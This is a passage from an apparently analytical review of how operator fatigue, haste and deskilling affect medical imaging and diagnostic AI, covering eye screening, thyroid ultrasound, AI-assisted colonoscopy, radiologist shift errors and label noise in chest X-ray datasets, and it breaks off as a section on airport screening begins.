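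Chance could easily explain the small differences in refusal rates. The rates of patients with no image at all differ much more, with nurse 1's almost five times nurse 2's. Some of this gap may reflect when each examiner gave up. An examiner who submits every doubtful picture will have more refusals and fewer missing images. The total in the last column is therefore the fairer comparison, and nurse 1 still has the worst total.

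Nurse 1 may also have had harder patients, since the study did not assign patients to examiners at random. All seven of nurse 2's missing images involved constricted pupils. Equipment also mattered, since 40% of the 47 patients examined with one of the two cameras had no image. But even if nurse 1 had examined all 47, about 13% of that nurse's other patients would still have had no image, so the camera can't be the whole explanation.

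The day-by-day analysis covers only the student. On the first day, IDx-DR could not analyse 46.9% of the student's images, but by the fourth day it could analyse all of them. After a 196-day break during the pandemic, it could not analyse 18.8%, which could be as few as 3 patients out of 16. Over the same period, the average time per patient fell from 219 seconds to 137, then rose to 165 after the break.

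This learning curve made the student both faster and better, with no tradeoff between speed and accuracy, so a short time per patient can be a sign of skill as well as hurry. Detecting fatigue would have required comparing the first and last patients of the same day. Hunfeld and colleagues reasonably suggest that "sufficient time for image acquisition" is likely to matter, but they did not vary the time available.

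### Twenty operators and five patients

Having many people scan the same patients is a stricter way to isolate the operator's effect. *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight medical students, three junior doctors and nine doctors with more experience. Each of the 20 spent up to ten minutes with each of five patients, chose an image and ran S-Detect, a program that labels a nodule "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant". S-Detect's accuracy averaged 71.3% but ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator.

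With five patients, each answer changes an operator's score by 20 points, so that wide range is only the difference between two correct answers and five. The results by patient show where the errors came from.

| Patient | Nodule | S-Detect correct |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cancer | 15% |
| B | Benign goitre | 90% |
| C | Cyst | 100% |
| D | Benign adenoma | 100% |
| E | Benign goitre | 55% |

Suppose that all 20 operators were equally good, and that each patient's scan had the chance of success shown in the table. Everyone would get C and D right. An operator who got the other three wrong would score 40%, and the probability of this is 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.45, or about 3.8%. An operator who got all three right would score 100%, with probability 0.15 × 0.90 × 0.55, or about 7.4%. A group of 20 such operators would include both scores about 42% of the time. The range from 40% to 100% is therefore compatible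 with no lasting differences between operators.

Four of the five nodules were benign, so a program that always answered "possibly benign" would have been 80% accurate, better than S-Detect. With only one cancer, the 15% in the first row is very weak evidence of how often S-Detect misses cancers in general.

The trial does provide good evidence that S-Detect's result depends on the particular scan. Patient E had one nodule, and S-Detect labelled it benign on about half the scans and malignant on the rest. Edström and colleagues think the choice of slice is the likely reason. They cite two studies of the breast version of S-Detect in which two views of the same lump led to different diagnoses in 11.6% and 18.1% of cases. Finding out whether some operators reliably produce better scans would require each operator to scan the same patients again, or to scan many more patients.

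In *The human variable*, a commentary on the trial, Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues (2026) warn that five patients are too few for firm conclusions. They also write that the divergence "clearly isolates the operator as the primary source of variation", which goes further than the data allow. The operator's experience didn't clearly improve S-Detect's accuracy. Expert assessors rated the experienced doctors' scanning technique 4.3 out of 5 and the students' 2.6, but S-Detect was right on 72.2% of the doctors' scans and 74.4% of the students'.

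The trial has no bearing on fatigue. Everyone had the same ten minutes per patient and finished within an hour.

### Rejected X-rays by hour of the day

Radiographers reject their own bad X-rays and retake them, and digital machines log each rejection. Counting rejections by hour or shift would be the most direct test of whether tired staff produce worse images.

Atkinson, Neep and Starkey (2019), in *Reject rate analysis in digital radiography*, analysed 90,298 images from an Australian emergency department, of which radiographers had rejected 8,578, or 9.5%. Each of the 20 busiest radiographers took over a thousand images, so the spread in their reject rates, from 5% to 17%, is far too large to be chance. The software had stored the time of each image and the radiographer's initials, but the paper reports rates by month, reason, person and type of examination, not by hour or shift. Bantas,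 Sweeney and Mdletshe (2023), in *Digital radiography reject analysis*, compared two New Zealand departments, with rates of 7.86% and 5.91%, by body part and reason. Neither study tested for an effect of fatigue.

The Australian data could probably settle whether there is a large effect. If a tenth of the images came from the last hours of night shifts, a rise in the rejection rate of about one percentage point would be detectable. The detectable rise would be somewhat larger after accounting for each radiographer having taken many images. As with the physicians' notes, the analysis would have to allow for differences between night and day patients. Radiographers rejected 17% of chest X-rays taken from the front with a portable detector, a harder technique used for patients too ill to stand, compared with 5% of standard ones taken from behind.

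A tired radiographer may take worse pictures and also be less strict about them, so fatigue could do harm even if the reject rate stayed flat. In a hypothetical example, a rested radiographer gets 10% of first attempts wrong and rejects nine in ten of the bad ones. A tired colleague gets 15% wrong and rejects six in ten. Both have a reject rate of 9%, but the tired radiographer accepts a bad picture in 6% of cases and the rested one in 1%. A useful study would therefore also have the accepted images graded by someone who doesn't know what hour they were taken.

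Ultrasound is harder to audit in this way because a sonographer discards a poor view by moving the probe, which leaves no rejected image to count.

### The cost of refusing bad images

A big advantage of an automatic quality check is that it can detect a blurred image without identifying whether the cause was fatigue or a faulty lens. It also applies the same standard throughout a night shift, when a radiographer's judgement may become less consistent.

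The extra work an automatic quality check creates depends on how often it is wrong. Cheung, Vimalesvaran and colleagues (2024), in *Automating quality control in cardiac magnetic resonance*, built a check that reports on a heart scan three seconds after the scanner finishes. Specialists judged that 66 of 309 test clips (21%) were so badly positioned that they should be repeated. The sensitivities and specificities in the paper imply that the check would flag about 56 of those, along with about 37 of the 243 good clips, so roughly four in ten retakes would be needless. The researchers had deliberately collected many poor scans. If only 5% of clips were bad and the check were equally accurate, about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms. A hospital could reduce false alarms by changing the threshold, but the check would then miss more bad clips.

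A few retakes can start a queue in a crowded clinic. The German student's fastest average was 137 seconds per patient, and at that pace 24 patients take 55 minutes. If five of them need a second set of pictures, the total rises to 66 minutes, and a clinic receiving 24 patients an hour falls further behind every hour. The nurse may respond by spending less time on each patient, which could produce more bad pictures and more refusals. This loop is a guess that fits what the Thai nurses described, and none of these studies tested it.

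Retakes are also pointless if the operator can't fix the cause. Cheung and colleagues' check scores bad positioning, which the radiographer can correct, separately from movement caused by breathing or an irregular heartbeat, which may require a different type of scan. Eye drops can widen a narrow pupil. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided them because the drops can cause a dangerous rise in eye pressure, though a study they cite found this in only 2 of 6,760 people.

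A clinic can also use what a poor image does show. In *Prostate MRI quality improvement*, Dias, Barentsz and colleagues (2026) advise radiologists not to give an inadequate scan the usual cancer-risk score and generally to repeat it, but they note that a large lesion may still be visible and a doctor could target it. The same reasoning would suit eye screening. Blur is more likely to hide disease than to imitate it, so a poor picture with obvious bleeding could justify an immediate referral, while one that shows no disease would need a retake. This would keep the check where it is most useful and save the nurse some time.

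Checks of sharpness and brightness will not catch a clear picture of the wrong slice through a nodule, which may be a more important problem in ultrasound than blur or poor brightness. An image that barely passes may also be worse than those the developers used for testing, so some distribution shift remains even after the worst images are rejected.

A system that refuses images could help measure the effect of operator state by logging the time of each refusal and the operator's hours on shift. Comparing the same operator's early and late patients, adjusted for patient age and pupil size, would show the effect of time on shift, which Hunfeld and colleagues' examiner table omits. The clinic should count only first attempts, because retakes would otherwise hide the bad pictures of operators who had time to replace them.

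## Colonoscopies late in the session, with and without AI

A sharp colonoscopy video can still leave out part of the bowel. The doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera at its tip to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly pulls it back while looking for polyps, which are growths on the bowel's lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor usually removes them during the examination. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, cite an estimate that each one-percentage-point rise in this rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing before the next scheduled examination.

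A doctor can overlook an adenoma that is on the screen, or fail to point the camera at it. Software that draws a box around suspicious growths helps only with those on the screen, because the model analyses the doctor's video. If the doctor hurries past a fold, the model never receives an image of what lies behind it. Some systems therefore also time the withdrawal, warn a doctor who is moving too fast and point out stretches of colon that the camera missed.

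The doctor is both the operator, who produces the video, and the reviewer, who decides whether a marked spot is a polyp. Doctors can also make mistakes as reviewers. In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), experts later checked the videos of 1,293 patients. The software had marked 99% of the polyps that the experts could see, but doctors using it still missed 15% of them, while doctors without it missed 28%. The software had also marked at least one spot in every patient who had no polyps.

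The studies in this section compare times of day or positions in a doctor's schedule. None of them measured how tired the doctors were.

### Early and late examinations in Wuhan

Lu and colleagues combined 1,780 patients from two randomised trials at one hospital in Wuhan, China. In the 2019 trial, six doctors examined 704 patients, using software that monitors the withdrawal of the colonoscope for about half of them. In the 2020 trial, four doctors examined 1,076 patients in four groups: no AI, software that marks growths, software that monitors the withdrawal, and both together.

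An examination counted as early if it ended between 8:00 and 10:59 or between 13:00 and 14:59, and as late if it ended between 11:00 and 12:59 or between 15:00 and 16:59. "Late" therefore means late in a half-day session and includes the last patients before lunch.

Without AI, doctors found adenomas in 13.73% of patients seen early in a session and 5.70% of those seen late. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 2.42 times as high in the early group (95% confidence interval 1.31–4.47). With AI of any type, the rates were 22.95% and 22.06%, and the difference was not significant. Lu and colleagues concluded that AI could eliminate the decline.

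A significant decline in one group and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two declines differ. Among patients whose doctors had only the marking software, detection fell from 25.3% to 14.7% (p = 0.08), so the paper counts this as another group with no significant difference. But this fall of 10.6 percentage points was larger than the 8.0-point fall without AI. The group had only 268 patients, too few for even a fall of that size to be statistically significant.

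An interaction test compares the declines directly. The paper doesn't report one, but its counts are enough to calculate it. From the raw counts, the early-to-late odds ratio is 2.63 without AI and 1.05 with it, so

ratio of odds ratios = 2.63 / 1.05 ≈ 2.5

standard error of its logarithm = √(1/49 + 1/308 + 1/15 + 1/248 + 1/157 + 1/527 + 1/105 + 1/371) ≈ 0.34

The eight numbers under the root are the counts of patients with and without a detected adenoma, early and late, in the two groups. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.3 to 4.9, with p ≈ 0.007. The decline was 7.1 percentage points smaller with AI (0.5 to 13.8, p ≈ 0.04). This is decent evidence that the decline really was smaller with AI, but it depends heavily on the 15 late patients in whom unassisted doctors found an adenoma. If they had found adenomas in 20 of the late patients, the p-value for the ratio would have been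 about 0.05.

### Marking growths or monitoring the doctor

Splitting the AI group by type of software changes the picture.

| Software | Early | Late | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 of 357 (13.7%) | 15 of 263 (5.7%) | −8.0 |
| Marks growths | 42 of 166 (25.3%) | 15 of 102 (14.7%) | −10.6 |
| Monitors withdrawal | 68 of 349 (19.5%) | 55 of 275 (20.0%) | +0.5 |
| Both | 47 of 169 (27.8%) | 35 of 99 (35.4%) | +7.5 |

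The same interaction test gives a ratio of 1.3 (p ≈ 0.5) for marking alone and 2.7 (p ≈ 0.007) for monitoring alone. The marking software raised detection at both times but did not clearly reduce the decline. The uncertainty is large, since the interval for marking alone runs from about 0.6 to 3.3, and that group came entirely from the second trial while the unassisted patients came from both. Still, the evidence that AI offsets the late decline is much stronger for software that corrects the operator than for software that only analyses the operator's video.

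The withdrawal times also suggest that hurry played a part. International guidelines recommend at least six minutes. Without AI, the share of withdrawals under six minutes rose from 47% early in the session to 57% late in the session, while with AI it was 19% in both periods.

But the extra fast withdrawals explain very little of the fall in detection. Among unassisted examinations with a withdrawal of six minutes or more, detection still fell from 17.5% to 7.1%. If the late examinations had included the same share of fast withdrawals as the early ones, their overall detection rate would have been about 6.0% instead of 5.7%. Doctors may have paid less attention late in the session or looked behind fewer folds in the same time. Late patients may also have had fewer adenomas.

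### Were late patients different?

Late patients were on average 1.6 years younger than early ones, and fewer had come for screening (56% compared with 64%). Bowel preparation was adequate in 89% of late patients and 88% of early ones. Lu and colleagues adjusted for all three factors, but late patients could still have differed in ways the hospital didn't record.

Differences between early and late patients could more easily explain the decline in detection than AI's effect on it. Both trials randomly assigned patients to AI or no AI, regardless of the time of day. If late patients had fewer adenomas, detection should have fallen in both groups.

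The hour-by-hour results are less trustworthy. At four in the afternoon, unassisted doctors found no adenomas in 54 patients, while doctors with AI made 9 finds in 37 patients. The first trial left about half its patients unassisted, and the second only a quarter. At four o'clock 59% of patients were unassisted, compared with 27% at noon, so the four o'clock patients probably came mostly from the first trial and the noon patients mostly from the second. Comparing those hours therefore partly means comparing two trials with different doctors. The difference between the trials hardly affects the main result, because the unassisted share was 34% in early sessions and 36% in late ones.

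Research on colonoscopy without AI gives mixed support for the idea that fatigue makes doctors find fewer adenomas later in the day. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which doctors working a full day found adenomas in 26.1% of morning patients and 21.0% of afternoon patients. They also cite studies in which the decline disappeared when doctors worked three-hour shifts or had 45-minute appointments. This suggests that the doctors' schedules cause the decline, since a shorter shift shouldn't change which patients come in the afternoon.

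The largest studies have conflicting results on whether adenoma detection falls during the day. *Adenoma Detection Rate Falls at the End of the Day* (Marcondes, Gourevitch and colleagues, 2018) analysed 86,624 reports and found lower detection after a doctor's seventh colonoscopy of the day. *Endoscopist fatigue estimates and colonoscopic adenoma detection in a large community-based setting* covered 76,445 screening and surveillance colonoscopies by 126 doctors at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system. Detection in that study was no lower in the afternoon or after more procedures, according to Healio's *Endoscopist fatigue does not affect adenoma detection rate for colonoscopy* (2017). The Kaiser doctors did a median of six procedures a day, so perhaps most of them stopped before fatigue had much effect.

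Running late may matter separately from fatigue, since a doctor who is behind schedule at nine in the morning may be hurried without being tired. *Delays in colonoscopy start time are associated with reductions in adenoma detection* (2020) found lower detection when examinations started long after their scheduled time, even after adjusting for the doctor and the time of day.

### Results from Denmark, Montreal and three Chinese centres

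More recent studies have not found the Wuhan pattern. The table shows adenoma detection rates in two of them, which both used software that marks growths.

| Study | Early and late | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 795 patients | Before and after noon | 46.7% → 46.3% | 57.7% → 61.9% |
| Montreal, 1,700 colonoscopies | 1st–3rd and 4th–7th of the day | 39.4% → 40.9% | 49.9% → 39.9% |

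The Danish figures come from Lagström, Bräuner and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*. Four centres alternated between two weeks with AI and two weeks without. AI helped in both the morning and the afternoon, but unassisted detection didn't fall after noon, so there was no decline to offset. Lagström and colleagues note that no room handled more than seven colonoscopies a day, and they warn that polyp-detection software cannot make up for poor technique.

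The Montreal study found the reverse of the Wuhan result. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that AI's advantage disappeared after a doctor's third procedure. The researchers suspect alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings after seeing too many. That is plausible for software that marks something in every healthy bowel, but the abstract has no data on how often doctors ignored the marks. It also compares a significant change with a non-significant one, as Lu and colleagues did. An interaction test based on its confidence intervals gives p ≈ 0.06, so the Montreal evidence that AI does harm late in a session is weaker than the Wuhan evidence that it helps.

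Zhang and colleagues' trial at three Chinese centres measured the share of polyps visible on the video that doctors missed. This measure is useful because it doesn't depend on how many polyps late patients have. Without AI, doctors missed 31% of visible polyps between eight and ten in the morning, 40% between ten and noon, 32% between noon and two, and 26% between two and four. With software that marked growths and monitored withdrawal speed, they missed 20%, 13%, 11% and 16% in the same periods.

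Zhang and colleagues describe the two hours before noon as the most tiring and conclude that AI offset part of the effect of fatigue. The late-morning peak in misses fits that account, but the last two hours had the fewest misses, which would be unexpected if fatigue had built up all day. The breakdown covers only about two-thirds of the unassisted group's polyps.

Software with withdrawal monitoring may therefore prevent a decline in detection late in a session, but the evidence for this comes from one hospital. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis*, a small study of two doctors, found no significant differences in adenoma detection and recommended measuring fatigue with independent tools. Such measurements would help distinguish the effects of a doctor's fatigue from those of an unusual mix of patients that afternoon.

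### Unaided detection in Poland

Using AI may also change how doctors perform when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced marking software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In examinations without AI, detection fell from 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The odds ratio, adjusted for patients' age and sex, was 0.69 (0.53–0.89).

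Fatigue builds up over hours and fades with rest, so it should lower detection late in a session. An effect of regular AI use would instead build up over weeks. It would already be present for the first patient of the morning, and a break would not remove it.

Loss of skill also differs from loss of effort. A doctor who has lost skill misses adenomas even when trying hard, and presumably needs practice to recover, while one who has come to rely on the AI's boxes may just look less carefully without them. Scientific American quotes the Polish researchers' explanation that continuous exposure to AI can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which is closer to lost effort.

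Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit reduced effort better than lost skill.

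The two results may also differ because the researchers counted different things. In Poland, advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, were as common per examination after AI was introduced as before. The additional growths missed were therefore probably less serious, and the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths.

Some of the apparent deskilling in the Polish result could also be ordinary fatigue or hurry from a heavier workload. The doctors did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the period before AI and 1,382 in the period after, counting those with AI and leaving out the first 100 at each centre. That is a rise of 74%, but the researchers' regression included neither workload nor time of day. The review *Augmentation or erosion* adds seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible causes.

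If the Polish effect is real, it also complicates the Wuhan result. Doctors there switched between assisted and unassisted patients during the same trial, and may have looked less carefully when the software was off. Their unassisted detection rate of 5.70% late in the session could then be lower than that of equally tired doctors who had never used AI.

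## Radiologists' errors by length of shift

Radiologists write reports on scans for other doctors to act on. Years later, developers may use the same reports to teach a model which scans show disease. The radiologist is then an operator who supplies the model's training labels, whereas the colonoscopist supplies its images.

Hospitals record when radiologists write their reports, and a second radiologist often checks them, so radiology has more data on hours worked than most jobs. The clinical studies counted errors and hours but did not measure fatigue, though some laboratory studies asked radiologists how tired they felt. None of this research tested an AI model, so the link between a tired radiologist and a worse model rests on reasoning and arithmetic.

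### What a discrepancy rate measures

In many hospitals, a resident (a doctor training in radiology) writes a preliminary report overnight, and a senior radiologist reads the same scan in the morning. The *discrepancy rate* is the share of reports on which the two disagree. A major discrepancy is usually one that could change the patient's treatment.

*Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* distinguishes a discrepancy from an error, because an error requires an independent standard of what is correct. When two radiologists disagree, the senior one may be wrong. If both overlook the same nodule, there is an error but no discrepancy.

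The measured error rate also depends heavily on who checks the reports and what they count. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, counted every difference that senior radiologists noticed in 993 overnight scans in Nottingham and found a rate of 14.5%, or 1.8% for major discrepancies alone. An American company whose radiologists read scans remotely recorded a major discrepancy rate of only 0.15%, but this doesn't establish that its radiologists were twelve times as good. Comparing different hours at the same hospital is safer, provided the second readers are equally strict about all of them.

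### The last two hours of the night

*Increased Error Rates in Preliminary Reports Issued by Radiology Residents* (Ruutiainen and colleagues, 2013) shows the clearest rise in errors late in a shift. Of the 8,062 preliminary reports it covers, all from 12-hour night shifts at one American hospital, 79 had major discrepancies. The paper gives the rate of major discrepancies as 2% in the last two hours and 1% before that. The percentages in its results table imply 23 discrepancies in about 1,185 late reports (1.9%) and 56 in about 6,877 earlier ones (0.8%).

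The rate stayed between 0.7% and 1.0% in each earlier two-hour block and then jumped in the last one. Most blocks had only about a dozen discrepancies, so a gentle rise before the jump could have gone undetected. The residents wrote fewer reports in the last two hours than in either of the two blocks before, so they were not unusually busy at the end.

Harder cases explain some of the increase. CT and ultrasound scans had far more discrepancies than X-rays. The raw odds of a major discrepancy were 2.4 times as high in the last two hours of a shift, and adjusting for the type of scan, the patient and the workload reduced the odds ratio to 1.94 (95% confidence interval 1.18–3.21). The adjustment doesn't account for everything that makes one CT scan harder to read than another.

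Stricter checking of late readings by the senior radiologists is a less convincing explanation. If residents made errors at the same rate all night and the senior radiologists caught every late error, they would have to have caught only about 42% of the earlier ones to produce the observed pattern. Some difference in strictness is possible, but one that large seems unlikely.

The hospital then cut its weekday night shifts to ten hours. *Reducing the Impact of Fatigue on Resident Major Discrepancy Rate* (Itri, Ruutiainen and Scanlon, 2011) reports that the rate of major discrepancies fell from 1.0% to 0.5%. Removing the worst two hours would have lowered the average only to between 0.8% and 0.9%, so the rate in the remaining hours must have fallen too. Residents may have paced themselves differently, but the shorter shifts also began in July, when American residents move up a year, and the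 study had no comparison group.

### Millions of examinations

*Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) analysed 2,922,377 examinations from the company with the 0.15% rate. The 4,294 major discrepancies occurred nine hours into the shift on average and were most common between hours 10 and 12. If radiologists spread their work evenly over a 12-hour shift, the average examination would come six hours in. The error rate therefore probably rose late in the shift, unless radiologists also did most of their reading then. Calculating the size of the rise would require the number of examinations in each hour.

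Their result on workload is weaker than it looks. Shifts with a major discrepancy contained 119 examinations on average, compared with 68 for all shifts. But a radiologist who reads more scans has more chances to make a mistake. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be roughly

mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

where 60.24 is the standard deviation of the number of examinations per shift. The workload figures are almost exactly what a constant error rate would produce.

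AuntMinnie's *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* describes a Dutch study with the same problem. Radiologists in the study worked 21% harder on days when they made an error. A constant risk of error per scan would produce that figure if the standard deviation of a radiologist's daily output were 46% of the average. The study found no significant increase in errors towards the end of the day.

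Studies that compare individual scans avoid this problem. Medical Xpress' *Diagnostic errors in neuroradiology* (2023) describes one that matched scans with errors to scans without errors by radiologist and type of examination. Errors were associated with busier shifts and weekends, but also with longer reading times, which suggests difficult cases more than haste. *Computed tomographic colonography* found that the detection rate on CT scans of the bowel dropped by roughly 40% once a radiologist had reported five or more in a day. Average reading time fell from 19.9 to 16.4 minutes at one centre and did not change at the other.

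In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020), Patel and colleagues found an error rate of 2.0% by day and 3.0% at night across 10,090 scans read by 32 radiologists who had finished their residency. In *Daytime, evening, and overnight* (2023), Zhou, Hanna and colleagues analysed 5,883,980 remotely read examinations. For common examinations, the major discrepancy rate was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. The paper also gives a risk ratio of 0.57 for this comparison, which is hard to reconcile with such similar rates. The difference between day and night was larger for advanced scans.

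| Study | Comparison | Rates | Ratio | Extra per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruutiainen and colleagues | Last two hours of the night and earlier | 1.9% and 0.8% | 2.4 | 11 |
| Patel and colleagues | Second and first half of the night | 3.7% and 2.5% | 1.5 | 12 |
| Zhou and colleagues, advanced scans | Overnight and daytime | 0.23% and 0.15% | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The last two rows have the same ratio, but one amounts to an extra error in every 84 scans and the other to an extra discrepancy in every 1,250. The absolute difference matters more than the ratio to hospitals and to anyone who uses the reports as labels.

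Night shifts combine long hours with a body clock set for sleep. Daytime figures from Patel and colleagues' study, reported in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* (Yee, 2020), help to separate the two. The error rate rose from 1.1% in the first half of the day to 2.6% in the second, about the same as in the first half of the night. Hours worked therefore seem to matter even when the body clock is not a problem, though the daytime figures are based on only 44 errors.

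Radiologists could also make more errors at night because they have fewer colleagues, or none, to ask about a doubtful scan. RSNA's *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting* describes a Swiss study in which residents' preliminary reports were 16% less similar to the final versions by the end of a shift. Similarity rose when a rested colleague arrived. The colleague may have given advice or taken over some of the work, so this result doesn't show whether having someone to ask or having less work caused the rise.

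### Studies that found no late rise

Dean and colleagues found no significant link between discrepancies and the hour of the night, but the study was small. In the last two hours, 6 of 73 scans (8.2%) had a discrepancy that could have altered treatment, compared with 50 of 920 (5.4%) earlier. The ratio is 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 3.4. The interval is compatible with no rise and with the rise Ruutiainen and colleagues found.

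*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes a hospital where senior staff corrected slightly fewer reports at night than by day. Its radiologists handled fewer reports per hour at night (20, against 26 by day) and had 24 hours' rest before a night shift and 48 hours off afterwards. These conditions might explain the result, but the hospital didn't test them separately.

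The largest contrary evidence comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, followed 360 experts who read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. As the experts read up to 200 women's images without a break of 20 minutes or more, they became faster and recalled fewer healthy women for further tests. Cancer detection did not clearly change. In half of the trial, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so the order of the patients can't explain the drop in recalls.

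A modest loss of detection remains possible. The estimated odds of finding a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five extra women (interval 0.994 to 1.0008), which compounds to 0.92 over 200 women (0.79 to 1.03). The experts chose their own pace and breaks, and the main analysis measured time since the last break, so the results may not apply to a resident in the twelfth hour of a night shift.

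### Tired readers and the same images

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of harder cases at night by showing radiologists the same images when they are fresher and when they are tired. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, had 40 readers look for fractures in 60 bone examinations before and after a day's work. Their AUC fell from 0.885 to 0.852, and they felt more tired and had more trouble focusing their eyes.

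A follow-up with 44 readers, *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (2012), found that they detected lung nodules less accurately after a day's work. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, note that only residents' accuracy dropped, from 79% to 75%. In a third experiment they describe, 20 radiologists who had worked eight hours were as good at detecting major fractures as 20 others who had not.

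Night work had a larger effect in *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues, 2018). Twelve radiologists missed 72 of 180 fractures after a night shift, compared with 56 near the end of a normal day. After the night shift, their AUC was also lower (0.806 vs. 0.926) and they spent 45% longer on each case. The drift-diffusion model predicts this combination of more errors and slower decisions when fatigue weakens the evidence and the person is free to take more time.

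The "not fatigued" session took place at four in the afternoon, eight hours into a nine-hour shift. By then the radiologists had worked almost as long as they had before the morning session, so the gap between the two sessions mostly reflects working at night. A comparison with fully rested radiologists might have shown a larger gap.

These experiments are good evidence that tiredness itself can cause misses, but they are a poor guide to how often it does so at work. At least half of the test cases contained something to find, and the readers knew that no patient depended on their answers.

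### From a report to a label

Public collections of chest X-rays such as ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each contain more than 100,000 images. Their labels come from software that searched radiologists' reports for findings such as a collapsed lung, so a label is wrong if the radiologist missed the finding.

A miss that a senior radiologist corrects in the morning does not produce a wrong label if the dataset uses the final report. But many final reports have had only one reader, and errors that nobody catches become wrong labels. These errors may rise late in a shift, as may the ones that are caught, but discrepancy studies, including those above, count only caught errors.

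The rates for chest X-rays may also be lower than the averages suggest. Ruutiainen and colleagues' figures imply major discrepancies in about 0.4% of X-rays of all kinds, compared with 2.3% of CT scans. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* mentions older studies of lung nodules on chest X-rays, some of which found worse detection at the end of the day while others found no change.

For a simple estimate of the harm, suppose that each X-ray has two possible labels, that a model gives the true answer with probability p, and that labels are wrong with probability e. The model scores a point when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

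measured accuracy = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

A model that is truly right 95% of the time scores 94.1% when 1% of labels are wrong and 93.2% when 2% are, so doubling the label errors lowers the score by less than one percentage point. Long shifts have an even smaller effect, because only some reports come from late hours. In Ruutiainen and colleagues' data, late reports were about 15% of the total and raised the overall discrepancy rate from 0.8% to 1.0%. Label errors on that scale would lower the model's measured accuracy by about 0.15 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

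Changes in radiologists' caution could affect more labels than misses do. In the breast screening study, experts recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th case. If a developer used the recall decision as the label, 1.4% of labels would depend on when in the session the expert read the image, even if the experts missed no additional cancers.

### When a model learns the same misses

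The formula assumes that the model and the radiologist make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both are more likely to miss a faint nodule than an obvious one. Label errors from reports also tend to be missed findings. Of the 56 discrepancies in Dean and colleagues' study that could have altered treatment, 45 were findings that the resident had not mentioned.

In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 500 patients have a nodule. The radiologists who labeled the set missed 100 faint nodules and made no other mistakes, so 1% of the labels are wrong. A model that finds all 500 nodules with no false alarms scores 99%, because 100 of its correct answers disagree with the labels. A second model that misses the same 100 nodules as the radiologists scores 100%, although it finds only 80% of the nodules. If the radiologists had missed 200 faint nodules and the second model had missed the same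 200, it would still score 100% while finding only 60%.

Training on such labels can produce the second model. If radiologists miss 10% of obvious nodules at random, a model trained on their reports learns that a scan with an obvious nodule has a 90% chance of being labelled "nodule". With a cut-off of 50%, it still classifies the scan correctly. If they miss 60% of faint nodules, the model learns a 40% chance for those scans and reports them as normal. More data of the same kind would only make the 40% estimate more precise.

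Training on reports from many shifts gives a model some protection against the errors of tired radiologists. Suppose that radiologists miss 40% of faint nodules early in a shift and 60% late, and that late reports make up 15% of the data. They miss 43% overall, which is less than half, so the model still reports faint nodules. But the image may contain clues to the hour. If more of the late X-rays come from portable machines at the bedside, the model could learn a separate, lower probability for faint nodules on bedside images. It would then miss faint nodules in bedside patients at any time of day, as the tired radiologists did late in their shifts.

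## Inspection errors in factories and at airport checkpoints

Airports can discover some missed threats within seconds, whereas a hospital may take years to discover a missed nodule. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, and records a miss if the screener, the security officer who checks the images, lets the bag through. Airports can therefore compare misses early and late in a session without waiting for real weapons to appear.

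These records show how long screeners had been working, when their shifts began and how fast bags arrived, but not how tired they were. Most of the other evidence on inspection comes from experiments and factory studies of people working without AI, so its implications for AI models must again be inferred.

### Sensitivity and criterion

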